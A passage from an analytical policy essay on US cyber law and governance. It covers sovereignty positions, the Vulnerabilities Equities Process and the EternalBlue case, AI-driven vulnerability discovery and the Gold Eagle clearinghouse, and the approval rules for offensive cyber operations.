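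Paul Ney's speech clearly reflects Cyber Command's needs. He explained that the Pentagon cannot rely on countermeasures because it often cannot establish quickly enough that a hostile operation was unlawful and which state was responsible. He quoted Fischerkeller and Harknett on persistent engagement, and in the published version he thanked Corn for his help. Just Security's *The Defense Department’s Measured Take on International Law in Cyberspace* (2020) also connected the speech to persistent engagement, since Ney was addressing the law that governs that strategy.

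Ney said the Pentagon's strategy of disrupting hostile hackers at their source reflected his reading of the law. This is somewhat circular, because the department adopted the strategy and then cited it to support its legal view. Customary law does develop partly through state practice, but a state with an active cyber command can produce a lot of it. Ney also relied on the silence of other governments after publicly known intrusions. Governments may stay silent because they accept the intrusions as lawful, or merely because they want to avoid a quarrel.

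Ney added that his office was already applying this view when it reviewed operations. The Pentagon's lawyers therefore did not have to persuade the rest of the government before their interpretation affected what Cyber Command could do.

### The State Department's position

Lawfare notes that two State Department legal advisers, Harold Koh in 2012 and Brian Egan in 2016, gave speeches on the subject before Ney did. Koh told Cyber Command's lawyers that states must take one another's sovereignty into account. Egan said that breaking into computers abroad is not automatically illegal, but that it could violate international law in some circumstances even without force. He said government lawyers were still studying exactly when it would. His position was compatible with the rule that Corn and Taylor rejected a few months later.

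The CCDCOE's collection of national positions lists Ney's speech as the *National position of the United States of America (2020)*, although on this point he was describing his own department's view. A year later, the US contribution to the United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021) largely returned to Egan's wording, so the Pentagon's more permissive formula had not become the whole government's settled view. Ney's successor, Caroline Krass, built on that contribution when she addressed Cyber Command's lawyers in 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's *Reflections on the DoD General Counsel’s Cyber Law Address* (2023).

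The United States has never said plainly whether sovereignty is a rule. A split between departments would explain this. In CyberScoop's 2022 article *Debate erupts at news the White House may scale back DOD cyber-ops*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies recalled that the State Department "refused to budge" in earlier arguments over operations, and that Trump's solution was to cut the department out. Lewis wanted the White House to make "a few decisions on where sovereignty applies," which suggests that nobody had made them. But he was describing fights over approving operations, so his account is only indirect evidence of a legal disagreement.

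Both departments may also benefit from vagueness. Diplomats can protest intrusions into American networks without having declared such intrusions lawful, and the Pentagon can keep operating. Egan's remark makes some internal disagreement likely, but the government would have reason to stay silent even if the departments agreed.

### What other governments say

Other governments have become much more willing to state a view. The table compares how six well-known positions would apply to the overwritten files.

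| Government or body | Year | Legal status of sovereignty | Overwriting files without damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2018 | No separate rule | Lawful unless it amounts to coercion |
| France | 2019 | Rule, which unauthorized entry can breach | Probably unlawful |
| Netherlands | 2019 | Rule with unsettled boundaries | Unclear |
| US Defense Department | 2020 | No general ban established | Usually lawful, after legal review |
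| Germany | 2021 | Rule with a minimum threshold | Probably lawful if the effects are negligible |
| African Union | 2024 | Rule with no minimum threshold | Unlawful without permission |

France and the African Union take positions among the strictest on sovereignty in cyberspace. France treats "any unauthorised penetration" of its systems by another state as a breach, according to CCDCOE's *Scenario 01*, which notes a similar claim by Iran. Most governments that accept a sovereignty rule want some threshold for a breach. Norway judges each case by the nature, scale and consequences of the intrusion, according to its entry in the CCDCOE collection. The Czech government does not consider it a violation when an investigator views a public website hosted abroad, an example given in a Czech paper in a United Nations database.

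A Council of Europe briefing by Agnes Kasper, head of the CCDCOE's law branch, counted 35 states and two international organizations with published positions. The briefing is undated, but the number is probably a little higher in 2026. Thailand published a position in July 2025, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* (2025), and Slovenia followed in 2026. The African Union and the European Union together represent 82 states, although joint declarations are usually less detailed than national ones.

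Kasper and Karine Veersalu also surveyed NATO, and ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarizes their findings. As of early 2026, 17 of the 32 allies had issued national positions, ten more were covered only by the EU's declaration, and five had published nothing. Most treat sovereignty as a rule, and Britain is the main exception, with some American support. Most would probably see a breach if an operation caused substantial harm on another state's territory, but not if its effects were negligible. They would judge cases in between individually.

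The United Nations talks that ended in 2025 did not resolve whether sovereignty is a rule in cyberspace. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, list France, the Netherlands, Brazil, Japan and the African Group among those who supported a rule. Israel urged caution about using the talks to settle the matter. All member states accepted a statement, compatible with both positions, that hacking below the level of force may still be contrary to principles such as sovereignty or non-intervention.

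### How far the agencies' lawyers shaped the law

The case for the cyber agencies' influence is strongest inside the Pentagon. The department's view became more permissive after it acquired a cyber command, that command's senior lawyer argued for the new view in public, and the general counsel later thanked him for help in presenting it. The State Department had left more room for a sovereignty rule, and the American text of 2021 suggests that the Pentagon did not fully persuade the rest of the government. In Britain, Wright's speech protected GCHQ's interests, but no public evidence shows that GCHQ's lawyers changed his mind.

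Governments with capable cyber agencies do not always reject the rule. The French position came from the Ministry of the Armed Forces, which runs France's cyber command. According to Dutch press reports, Dutch intelligence officers had secretly watched Russian government hackers from inside the hackers' network, yet the Netherlands accepts the rule. So do Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence closely with the NSA and GCHQ. China calls sovereignty in cyberspace "a legally binding principle" in a paper held in the United Nations database, but this position has not visibly restrained its Ministry of State Security. Some of these governments may expect the rule to restrict others more than themselves.

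The rival explanation is that the law was unsettled. In early 2017 hardly any government had published a detailed view, and a lawyer with no stake in cyber operations could have agreed with Corn and Taylor that the evidence for a rule was thin. That explanation has become less convincing as dozens of governments have published their views, most of them in favor of a rule. Britain still restated in 2022 that it sees no such rule. Its lawyers can reply that what states do matters as well as what they declare, and that governments still rarely accuse a particular state of violating sovereignty by hacking. The uncertainty made the permissive view defensible, and Cyber Command's need to operate in foreign networks helps explain why the Pentagon preferred it.

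## The Vulnerabilities Equities Process and the choice to disclose or keep software flaws

Even an operation that every government considers lawful needs a way into the target's network. When that way in is a zero-day, the same flawed software often runs in hospitals, banks and ministries at home. Telling the maker about the flaw protects the public, but it also protects the people the agency wanted to spy on. American departments use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. "Equities" is Washington jargon for the interests each department has at stake.

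The VEP is a purely domestic limit, so the verification problem that counts against cyber treaties does not apply, and the agencies' own influence should be easier to see.

### From a secret directive to Heartbleed

President George W. Bush signed NSPD-54, a classified cybersecurity directive, in January 2008. The directive led to a plan for using the government's offensive capabilities to defend American systems, and officials created the VEP under that plan, according to the current VEP charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). The first written policy took effect on 16 February 2010 and made the NSA's defensive branch the secretariat. It stayed secret until the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for a copy and received a redacted one in 2015.

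Departments made limited use of the process at first, and Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, later acknowledged that they should have followed it more fully. In December 2013, the review group that Obama had appointed after the Snowden leaks recommended that the government normally get flaws fixed, and keep them secret only rarely and briefly to gather high-priority intelligence. The White House then revived the process and put its own staff in charge.

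The public learned about the process because of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that encrypted much of the web's traffic. Attackers could use it to read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. The flaw had been in the code for about two years when a Google engineer and a Finnish security company found it independently, within weeks of each other. After its disclosure in April 2014, people around the world rushed to install the fix. Bloomberg reported a few days later that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it. The NSA and the White House denied this, and no public evidence has confirmed the report.

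Daniel responded on 28 April by publishing the questions he wanted answered before an agency kept a flaw secret. They included how widely people used the software, how likely somebody else was to find the flaw, and whether the agency could get the same intelligence another way.

In 2015 the NSA said on its website that it had historically disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that had gone through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. The rest were flaws that the makers fixed before the NSA told them, or that the NSA kept for national security reasons.

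The 91 percent figure is hard to interpret because the NSA gave no total, so the other 9 percent could have been five flaws or five hundred. A flaw in every copy of Windows also counted the same as one in a program that hardly anybody used. Reuters reported, citing current and former officials, that the NSA often used flaws in its own operations before disclosing them. The agency could therefore have exploited a flaw for years, told the maker when it was no longer useful, and still counted it as disclosed.

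### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. According to a Washington Post investigation in May 2017, the NSA had used it for more than five years. Former officials told the Post that some colleagues had considered the flaw so dangerous that they discussed telling Microsoft. The agency kept the flaw secret because the tool produced exceptionally good intelligence.

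The Shadow Brokers, the group that leaked the NSA's Territorial Dispute tool, announced in August 2016 that they had stolen NSA hacking tools. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of these tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. The group published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May hackers released WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files, demanded a ransom, and used EternalBlue to spread to other machines without the fix. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the health service's 236 hospital and care trusts, and thousands of appointments were cancelled. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for WannaCry. Russian military hackers used EternalBlue that June in the NotPetya attack.

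Microsoft had given customers a fix two months earlier, so the NSA was not solely responsible for the damage. But many organizations update slowly, and far fewer vulnerable machines would have remained by 2017 if the NSA had disclosed the flaw in, say, 2012. The agency also failed to secure its own tools. That failure is separate from the decision to keep the flaw, but a government that cannot protect its tools has reason to keep fewer of them.

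Five days after WannaCry appeared, a bipartisan group in Congress led by Senators Brian Schatz and Ron Johnson introduced the PATCH Act. The bill would have written the process into law, made the secretary of homeland security chair of the review board, and required reports to Congress. It never came to a vote. That November the White House instead released the charter, an unclassified policy that any president can change without Congress's approval. The Washington Times (2017) described it as the first public explanation of how the government decided whether to disclose or keep software flaws. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) presented it as a response to demands for transparency that had grown since the Shadow Brokers leak.

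### One flaw's path through the charter

Suppose the NSA's hackers find a flaw in a widely used brand of internet router. If the flaw is newly discovered and not publicly known, the NSA must submit it for review. It sends the secretariat, which it also runs, a description of the flaw, a list of affected products, and a recommendation either to tell the maker or to "restrict" the flaw, meaning keep it secret for government use. The deadline is only "as soon as is practicable," so the agency has some control over when the process starts.

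The later steps are faster. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other departments. Any department that claims an interest has five business days to agree or disagree with the NSA's recommendation. If the Commerce Department objects, for example, the NSA's experts have seven business days to discuss the flaw with Commerce and try to reach agreement.

The officials are supposed to consider four kinds of interest. For defense, they ask how many people use the router, what an intruder could do with the flaw, and how likely hostile hackers are to "discover or acquire knowledge of" it, which covers theft as well as independent discovery. They also ask whether the maker would produce a fix and how many owners would install it. The answers can favor secrecy, since many people never update their routers and a published fix shows attackers where to look. For intelligence, they ask how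 valuable the flaw is, whether it reaches high-priority targets, and whether the agency has an alternative. The other two interests are relations with industry and other countries. The charter doesn't say how to weigh the four, so two careful officials could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

If these discussions don't settle a dispute, it goes to the Equities Review Board, which normally meets once a month. The board has members from ten departments and agencies: State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce, Defense, the CIA, the White House budget office, and the office of the director of national intelligence. The Defense Department's delegation includes Cyber Command and the spying and defensive sides of the NSA. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it cannot, although the charter does not specify how large a majority it needs. On this schedule,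 a disputed flaw would come to a vote roughly three to seven weeks after the NSA submitted it.

An agency that loses the board's vote has five business days to appeal to the National Security Council. If the board voted to disclose the flaw to the software's maker, disclosure waits until the council settles the appeal. The charter sets no deadline for the council, so an agency that wants to keep a flaw secret gains time by appealing.

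If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the NSA tells the router's maker, within seven business days when possible, and checks whether the maker acts. If the NSA keeps the flaw, the board reviews it every year until someone discloses it, publishes it or otherwise removes the danger. When an agency discovers that other hackers are exploiting a flaw the government has kept, it must report this immediately, and discussions must begin by the next business day. The board can also choose a middle option, such as limiting how the government uses the flaw or telling certain organizations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

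### Where the NSA has influence

The NSA runs the process's secretariat, which notifies departments, keeps records, helps organize discussions and writes the annual report. The secretariat must stay "neutral and independent," and the White House official in charge can give the job to another agency. No public evidence shows that the NSA has abused the role, but it is also the organization most likely to want to keep a flaw secret.

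Submitting flaws probably gives the NSA more influence. The government does not publish a breakdown of submissions by agency, but *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) describes the NSA as the government's main hackers, so it presumably finds a large share of the flaws. The agency that submits a flaw writes the first description and makes the first recommendation, and the charter presumes that it knows the flaw best. Treasury officials may know how many banks use a flawed router, but they generally cannot judge on their own what the NSA would learn by breaking into one in Tehran.

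Rob Joyce, who directed the process for the White House when it published the charter, had pushed to make the charter public. He was a career NSA officer who had led the agency's elite hacking unit. His experience gave him an unusual understanding of both sides of the decision, but it also meant that an official from the agency with the most to lose was running a process that is supposed to stand above any single agency.

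The charter lets agencies exclude flaws from the process if they are covered by agreements with partners or by certain "sensitive operations." The details are in a classified annex. Each agency reports its excluded flaws directly to the chair of the board. The other members learn only how many there are, so they cannot tell whether an agency is using the exemption for a few exceptional operations or for its most valuable tools.

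When agencies buy hacking tools from outside suppliers, they may be unable to submit the underlying flaws for review or disclose them. In the best-known case, in 2016, the FBI paid a company to unlock an iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. The FBI then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had bought the use of the method, not the technical details. The NSA has also bought from private suppliers. In 2012 it bought a subscription from Vupen, a French company that sold zero-days. Sellers have a strong reason to demand secrecy, since disclosure would destroy the value of their product. Under the charter, nondisclosure agreements with companies or foreign governments can limit what officials may disclose.

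Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, two former White House cybersecurity officials, proposed in 2016 that the government stop signing such agreements and move the secretariat to the Department of Homeland Security. The charter a year later included other changes reformers had wanted, such as published criteria, but it still allowed the agreements and left the secretariat where it was. This outcome suited the NSA, though the agency's position in the internal debate is not public.

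### Whether the NSA captured the process

The argument that the NSA captured the process relies mainly on EternalBlue. If any flaw was dangerous enough to disclose, this one was, and the NSA kept it for more than five years. Given the exemptions and the NSA's control of information, other departments plausibly could not have stopped the agency from keeping it. But the public does not know whether they tried, or even whether the flaw went through the review. The charter covers flaws discovered after February 2010, and the NSA may have found this one earlier.

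The counterargument is that the NSA wanted a way to disclose flaws. Healey and Daniel write that some were so dangerous that the agency's own hackers wanted to tell the software makers. Daniel led the process in the Obama White House, so he had unusually good access to the facts, but he also has some reason to defend his work. Healey has criticized Cyber Command's doctrine, so he is unlikely to make excuses for the agencies.

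In January 2020 the NSA took credit for reporting a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, which an intruder could have used to make malicious software look genuine. In April 2021 it reported flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers. American government agencies use both products heavily, so the NSA staff who defend government networks had a strong interest in fixing the flaws. The good publicity also helped the agency, since WannaCry had damaged its reputation.

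An agency can want the most dangerous flaws fixed and still resist letting others decide which flaws those are. The best evidence that the process limits the NSA would be a case in which the NSA fought to keep a valuable flaw, lost the vote, and had to disclose it, but no such case is public. A high disclosure rate would show little about whether the other departments could overrule the NSA if the NSA itself usually chose disclosure.

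In December 2019 Congress required annual reports on the process, including a public count of disclosed flaws. The first public count, for fiscal 2023, was 39. Of these, 29 were new that year, and the government had previously reviewed and kept the other 10. Annual review can therefore lead to disclosure, or at least officials do not keep every flaw indefinitely. But the report did not give the number they still held.

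If the NSA's old disclosure rate of 91 percent applied to the whole government in 2023, the 29 new disclosures that year would mean that officials kept roughly three new flaws. Healey estimated in 2016 that the government kept fewer than ten new zero-days a year and held dozens in total. The two estimates are consistent, but neither includes flaws that never entered the process.

### How often others find the same flaw

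The danger of keeping a flaw secret depends largely on whether someone else will find it, because the agency has left its own country exposed if a rival does. If nobody else finds it, secrecy does the public little harm unless someone steals the agency's tools.

Two 2017 studies estimated how often different parties find the same software flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group that developed them. It estimated that outsiders publicly disclosed about 5.7 percent of such flaws each year and that the average flaw stayed secret for almost seven years. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and OpenSSL. It concluded that at least two parties independently discovered between 15 and 20 percent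 of them within a year.

If others find a fixed share *r* of the remaining secret flaws each year, the share still secret after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. At 5.7 percent a year, 0.943^5 is about 0.75, so others would find about 25 of every 100 flaws within five years. At 15 percent, 0.85^5 is about 0.44, so they would find about 56.

| Share found by others each year | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
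|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 percent (RAND) | 6 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 44 of 100 |
| 15 percent (low end of Herr and colleagues) | 15 of 100 | 56 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

In a stock of 50 flaws, outsiders would find about three a year at the lower rate and about seven or eight at the higher rate. An official who believes the lower rate can reasonably keep a flaw for several years, but one who believes the higher rate should expect to lose most of the stock before long.

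The studies differ partly because they measured different things. RAND could count only flaws that became public, so its rate understates the danger by missing any that a Russian or Chinese agency had found and kept secret. Herr and colleagues studied popular software that many researchers were examining, and they included flaws simpler than those a spy agency would keep, so their rate may be too high for the NSA's stock. They also measured discovery over a year or less. Applying their rate over five years assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a flaw that survives the first year becomes no harder to find.

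Neither rate includes theft. The Shadow Brokers obtained many tools at once, and the security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used versions of NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers leak. Symantec thought the group might have copied them after observing an NSA attack. An agency that uses a flaw against a capable rival can therefore reveal the flaw to that rival.

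### What AI discovery changes

These rates come from a period when finding a serious flaw usually took a skilled person weeks or months, so they are not a reliable guide to how long a flaw will stay secret now. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and researchers access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws. The participants had verified more than 129,000 flaws by July, according to Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*. By its own count, the American government disclosed 39 in all of fiscal 2023. Most of the Glasswing flaws would probably be of little use to a spy agency, but there are enough of them that some could be flaws agencies had kept secret.

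Anthropic's AI model Mythos found 90 "critical" flaws and 141 "important" ones in a single month in SharePoint, Microsoft's widely used collaboration software, according to internal material described by Dudley in *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever*. Microsoft's engineers were rushing to fix them because they expected rivals to have similar tools within weeks. Google has found that flaws discovered by AI are more likely to allow remote code execution, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google*. Hacking agencies highly value flaws of this kind, which let an intruder run commands on someone else's computer from a distance.

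Knowledge of a secret flaw can now spread quickly, as it did with two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most of the world's websites. Researchers using AI reported them to PHP's developers in August 2026. Two members of an OpenAI-led security consortium had found one of the flaws independently, according to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*. This is a clear case of rediscovery, although researchers in the same consortium may have used similar models, which would have made them more likely to find the same flaw. On 21 October the NSA advised organizations that could not install the fix immediately to take their websites offline. Amazon had seen an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before they became public, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*. The attacker could have found them independently or learned about them from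 a leak.

Nobody has published a reliable rediscovery rate for flaws now that AI is used to find them. If others found half of the remaining secret flaws in a stockpile each year, to take a purely illustrative rate, they would know roughly 97 of every 100 after five years. The charter's annual reviews would then be much too slow, because half of the secret flaws would become known between one review and the next. It would also be difficult to review flaws one at a time at monthly meetings if agencies submitted thousands.

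The effect on agencies is less obvious. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, expects defenders to find many of the flaws that governments use. Che, in *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder*, describes zero-days going from scarce to abundant. Both could be right: agencies would lose the flaws they hold sooner but could replace them more easily, at least until developers had fixed the flaws in their code. An agency that can easily find another flaw gives up less by disclosing this one, so it would have less reason to fight the VEP.

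Disclosure also protects people less when developers and users cannot fix flaws and install updates quickly enough. Times Leader cites a study in which companies fully fixed only 26 percent of flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Attackers can work backward from a published fix to find the flaw, and AI can help them do it faster. Officials deciding whether to disclose a flaw therefore have to consider more carefully how quickly users will install the fix. Keeping the flaw secret is also risky, since a rival with a good AI model may find it anyway. Healey and Daniel argue that the expected surge in flaws found by AI requires changes to the American process.

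Companies now make some of these choices themselves. Through Glasswing, Anthropic decided which organizations could use Mythos first, and so which had the earliest chance to find and fix flaws. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* describes Glasswing as an attempt to build a private-sector equities process. The discussion features Ben Buchanan, a former White House AI adviser who now advises Anthropic, and Michael Sulmeyer, formerly the Pentagon's senior cyber policy official. The NSA cannot keep a flaw secret on its own if a company has already found it and told the software's maker.

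### Gold Eagle and the Pentagon's role

The Trump administration responded to the large number of software flaws being found with AI by creating a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. President Trump ordered its creation in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the White House announced its launch on 14 July, according to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). It is meant to collect reports of flaws, remove duplicates, check which are real, and help get the most important ones fixed. Participation is voluntary, and the government cannot force a company to fix anything.

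The Treasury Department leads the work. The order, quoted in Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*, directed Treasury to form the clearinghouse in consultation with several officials, including the secretary of war, as the administration now calls the defense secretary. The secretary's consultation runs through the director of the NSA, General Rudd, who also leads Cyber Command. Rudd therefore had an official part in designing a defensive program.

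Descriptions of the Pentagon's role since then differ. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists it as one of the program's three managers, along with Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect American networks. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes the program as housed in Treasury with Pentagon support. Defense Secretary Hegseth said the program put the cyber domain on "a wartime footing." At the launch, the administration did not disclose which agency ran daily operations or how it would protect the data, according to Mondaq's *The White House's "Gold Eagle" Cybersecurity Initiative* (2026).

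ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) reported that CISA and Treasury launched the program's software in August. The software sorts reports before they enter VINCE, an existing Carnegie Mellon University platform where researchers, software makers and officials coordinate disclosure. A CISA official said on 28 October that Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. He also said that most flaws did not need a fix, and that security teams should focus on systems exposed to the internet and flaws that attackers were already using.

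Outside experts doubted that the program had enough analysts or that Treasury was the right agency to lead it. Katie Moussouris, a longtime specialist in vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that a central collection of unfixed flaws would be a "juicy target" for foreign hackers. She also thought the clearinghouse could be valuable if it checked reports before they reached overworked developers and sent fixes to everyone affected.

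American government hackers might also be tempted to use the same collection of reports. Under the VEP charter, a flaw counts as publicly known once the software's maker knows about it, so it no longer qualifies for review. But users may remain exposed for weeks afterward, as they were with PHP. An agency that saw a report during that period could use the flaw against foreign targets without submitting it to the board. There is no public evidence that the NSA or Cyber Command does this with Gold Eagle reports. The administration could reduce suspicion by publishing a rule on whether either may see the reports and how it may use them.

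### Britain and China

The United Nations norm on software flaws only asks states to encourage responsible reporting, so governments have developed very different procedures. Britain's GCHQ published its version of the equities process in 2018. The default is to disclose, and specialists from GCHQ and other bodies consider whether there is good enough reason to keep a particular flaw secret. Disputes can go to a board and then to a committee chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, the defensive part of GCHQ. Officials review each flaw they keep secret at least once a year.

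Britain gives its defenders a more prominent place than the American charter does, but GCHQ has more control because the main decisions stay largely inside one organization. In exceptional cases, a dispute can go to the foreign secretary, who is responsible for GCHQ. An independent commissioner oversees the process. GCHQ also exempts flaws shared by a partner that has already considered whether to disclose them. A flaw that the NSA has reviewed and kept could therefore pass to British hackers without a new British decision. If British agencies rely heavily on shared American tools, the published process may cover only some of what they use.

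Under a rule that took effect in September 2021, China requires a company that learns of a flaw in its own network product to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The rule also restricts researchers from publishing details before a fix is available or sharing them with foreign organizations other than the product's maker. The ministry can use the companies' reports to warn Chinese users, but Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in *Sleight of Hand* (2023) that officials shared the reports with bodies tied to the Ministry of State Security.

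Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers had been using more zero-days, and thought the new rule was a likely reason. This is hard to confirm from outside China, because the hackers may also have become more skilled or bought flaws elsewhere. But the Chinese government has shown that it takes reporting seriously. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software, to the American foundation that maintains it. The industry ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly told the ministry as well.

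Collecting reports has not made China quick to protect its own systems. A week after the PHP flaws became public in October 2026, Chinese organizations had fixed only 4 percent of potentially vulnerable services, compared with more than a quarter in the United States, according to Che. A security ministry that wants to use flaws abroad might accept some delay at home, but the slow fixes could just as easily be due to poor maintenance. China's rule may still give its hackers an advantage that American law does not require companies to give American hackers. If Congress made reporting to Gold Eagle compulsory, the NSA's access to those reports would matter much more.

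## Who may approve a cyber operation

An agency that has kept a software flaw secret and used it to enter a foreign network still needs permission to do damage there. Since at least 2012, the White House, the Pentagon, the State Department and the intelligence agencies have argued over who gives that permission. The dispute was mostly secret, but a leaked directive, declassified files and officials who have spoken about it make it the best-documented case of Cyber Command defending its freedom to act.

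### Obama's directive

President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) in October 2012. The White House's *Fact Sheet on Presidential Policy Directive 20* (2013) disclosed little beyond a "whole-of-government approach," but Edward Snowden leaked the full text in June 2013.

PPD-20 set its strictest rules for operations that cause effects in foreign networks rather than only spy on them. The president had to approve any operation likely to have "significant consequences." The text posted by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, lists these as loss of life, significant property damage, significant retaliation against the United States, serious economic harm and serious damage to American foreign policy. Including foreign policy damage made the list very broad. Deleting a few files from a server in Germany would hurt nobody, but it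 might anger the German government enough to require the president's approval.

The directive had exceptions. A department head could order emergency action against an imminent threat, and commanders could use cyberattacks within a military action the president had already approved, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Cyber War Details Revealed*. Otherwise, the government was generally supposed to get the consent of countries where it expected an operation to have effects, unless the president decided not to ask.

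Nextgov reported that, in practice, most offensive operations needed White House approval. *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* (Lin, 2022) explains that the departments had to agree first. If the CIA feared losing a source of intelligence, or the State Department feared a quarrel with an ally, the dispute went to more senior officials and eventually to the cabinet. Even an objection that was later overruled could stop an operation, because the target might disappear during the discussions.

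Ash Carter, Obama's last defense secretary, wrote in 2017 that when Cyber Command produced something useful against Islamic State, the intelligence agencies "tended to delay or try to prevent its use," Federal Times (2017) reported. He also criticized the command, writing that it had never produced any effective cyber weapons against the group.

### The 2016 operation and the 35 countries

Carter was pressing Cyber Command to do more against Islamic State, and the command responded with Operation Glowing Symphony. Its operators used deceptive emails to get into the group's networks and then mapped them, according to CCDCOE's *Operation Glowing Symphony (2016)*. They planned to log in with administrators' passwords, delete videos and lock the propagandists out of their accounts.

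The accounts were on commercial hosting services in about 35 countries, many of them American allies. The Hill's *Anti-ISIS cyber op struggled with issue of notifying allies* describes how the cabinet disagreed in a series of White House meetings. CIA Director John Brennan, Secretary of State John Kerry, FBI Director James Comey and Director of National Intelligence James Clapper wanted to notify the countries. Carter, General Joseph Dunford and Admiral Michael Rogers, the head of Cyber Command, feared that a warning would leak.

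The Pentagon also thought it needed nobody's permission. Its officials argued that they already had authority to counter terrorists' use of the internet and that the operation would cause no harmful side effects (Nakashima, 2017, *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate*). A former official who understood the opposing view asked how Americans would react if an ally did the same to servers in the United States without warning.

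Rogers also ran the NSA under the dual-hat arrangement, so the head of the country's main signals intelligence agency was arguing against the director of national intelligence. In *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate* (Volz, 2020), one former official described part of the dispute as a classic choice between collecting intelligence and destroying its source. If the NSA's own collectors had shared the CIA's worries, the cabinet would have had to hear about them from Rogers, who had already sided with the military.

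The departments compromised. The government notified about 15 countries, and Cyber Command acted in only five or six, starting in November, weeks behind schedule, according to The Washington Times (2017). The National Security Archive later obtained internal files through freedom of information requests. Volz reported that the files show at least one agency had formally objected, and that resolving the objections took so long that the command could not carry out the operation as designed. Volz could not establish how long the delay lasted or how much it mattered.

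Officials also disagreed about whether the operation had worked. Cyber Command considered it a success, but about a month in, intelligence officers concluded that its effects were short-lived at best, because Islamic State was restoring the files or moving them to new servers. A former defense official told Nakashima that the military counted a temporary disruption as success, while intelligence analysts wanted proof of a lasting effect. Islamic State published less that winter, but it was also losing many of its propagandists on the battlefield.

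In a declassified review 120 days into the operation, the command warned that, without significant policy changes from the defense secretary's office, it was "limited in its ability to challenge ISIS." The review is one of the few public records of the command complaining about its limits in its own words. Current and former officials told Volz that frustration over the episode helped motivate the Trump administration to rewrite the rules.

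### What changed in 2018

According to WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded 'operational success,' Federal CISO says*, Trump rescinded PPD-20 in August 2018. He replaced it with NSPM-13. The memorandum is still classified, so the public knows it only through officials' descriptions. Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that it allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive operations. The White House could approve a mission in advance, and the Pentagon could then approve the individual operations within it.

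Under NSPM-13, the organization receiving the authority also took over coordination with other departments from the National Security Council staff, according to Gary Corn, formerly Cyber Command's senior lawyer. Some decisions stayed with the president. But according to a Washington Post account cited by Lin, the Pentagon could override a State Department objection without giving a reason and without the White House knowing. Sean Plankey, who worked on cyber policy in Trump's White House and before that on offensive weapons at Cyber Command, denied that the Pentagon could act unilaterally and said the policy had checks and balances.

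NSPM-13 made approval faster inside the executive branch, and Congress removed a legal obstacle that summer. American law requires the president to sign a written finding before a covert action and to inform the congressional intelligence committees. "Traditional military activities" are exempt, but lawyers disagreed about whether the exemption covered secret military hacking outside a war zone. Congress declared in the defense act for fiscal 2019 that it did. The act also authorized the military to disrupt active cyberattack campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran.

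John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, pushed the memorandum through. In his memoir, quoted in CyberScoop's *Biden administration is studying whether to scale back Trump-era cyber authorities*, he described the approval process he inherited as "frozen solid." He blamed the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies for wanting to keep a stranglehold on the Pentagon. He also blamed the Pentagon, which he said wanted no oversight from anyone, including the White House, and infuriated everyone else with its "all or nothing" approach.

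Bolton is a good witness because he also wanted more offensive operations and had no reason to make the Pentagon look unreasonable. His account is strong evidence that the Pentagon, which has its own hackers, fought a limit on its authority. But it is weaker evidence that the Pentagon caused the change, because Bolton, as the president's adviser, was already determined to make it.

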